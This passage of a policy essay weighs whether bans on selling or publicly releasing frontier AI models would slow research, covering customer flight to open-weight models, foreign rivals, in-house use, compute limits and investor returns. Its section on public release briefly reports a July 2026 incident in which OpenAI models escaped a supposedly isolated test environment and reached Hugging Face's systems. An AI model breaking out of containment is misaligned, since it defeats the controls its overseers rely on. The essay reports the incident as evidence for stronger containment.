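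There is little evidence that customers left after June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning or any remedy under their contracts, and they recommend open-weight models as a hedge. *Fable in Shackles* predicts that even some American companies will start running their own models. Both sources give reasons to expect customers to leave, but neither measures whether they did. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the following quarter, so growth in other sales more than made up for any customers who left. Some customers could also have kept buying Claude while preparing a backup, which wouldn't show in Anthropic's revenue until the next suspension.

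If the customers did leave, the effect on research would depend on who got their money. A customer who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI pays for research at OpenAI instead. A customer who downloads an open-weight model may pay only a cloud company for the machines to run it, and the developer gets little or nothing. *Fable in Shackles* suggests that cloud companies may be able to run open-weight models more cheaply than the developers can. A ban that pushed customers toward open-weight models could therefore reduce the money available for research even if people used just as much AI.

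Foreign developers would also have to overtake the Americans to replace them at the frontier. A developer nine months behind can spend its new income on catching up, but this spreads existing capabilities without advancing the most advanced ones. Few countries could try to reach the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski say the United States and China together account for about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by two to three and a half times a year.

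### What a ban on public release leaves out

If a rule covers only public release, developers and a few clients can still use the most capable models. The public would be safer from misuse by strangers but would have less chance to see what the models can do. The developers could keep using these models to build more powerful ones.

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards, the company's models got out of an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated and reached Hugging Face's systems. A ban on public release would not have prevented this. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of release and too little to how companies contain and use their models.

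Officials can restrict in-house use. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, though it did not limit how American employees could use the models. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend development as well as deployment in an emergency.

Regulators could also limit research directly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes limiting the computing used for AI research and taxing deployment according to a model's capability. The research limits would have almost the opposite effect of a sales ban, because they would free machines to serve customers, whereas a sales ban would free them for research. The limits would therefore slow progress more and hurt a company's income less, at least until its existing models became outdated. But inspectors would find them much harder to enforce. Anyone can see whether a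 model is on sale, but checking how a company uses its chips requires access to its data centers or records.

### Whether investors would keep paying

The best reply to all these workarounds is that investors fund research because they expect to profit from it later. They might not mind a company using its model only in-house for six months, but they would have little reason to fund research whose results it could never sell.

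Suppose a new generation of models costs $50 billion to develop and would earn $100 billion on release, and investors want a return of 15% a year. A one-year delay reduces the present value of that income to $87 billion, and a three-year delay reduces it to $66 billion, which is still more than the models cost. After a five-year delay the value is slightly less than $50 billion, and investors would refuse to fund development. They would also refuse if they thought a permanent ban was more likely than not. Competition from rivals and the expense of idle machines would shorten the delay investors would accept, perhaps to a year or two, but a delay of a few weeks would barely reduce the value.

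A ban expected to last for years could slow research well before a company ran out of money, because the company would stop signing contracts for the machines it needed later. The ban would take longer to affect companies that have already raised the money. Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't take back the cash the company received for them, and the founders control a majority of votes on most matters. A government might also pay for research if it wanted the model for its armed forces.

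Investors would also have to believe that the ban would last. If they expected officials to give way, as the skeptic does, they would keep paying for research so that the company had the best possible model ready when the ban ended. The company could then develop several generations of models that only its own staff and a few clients had used.
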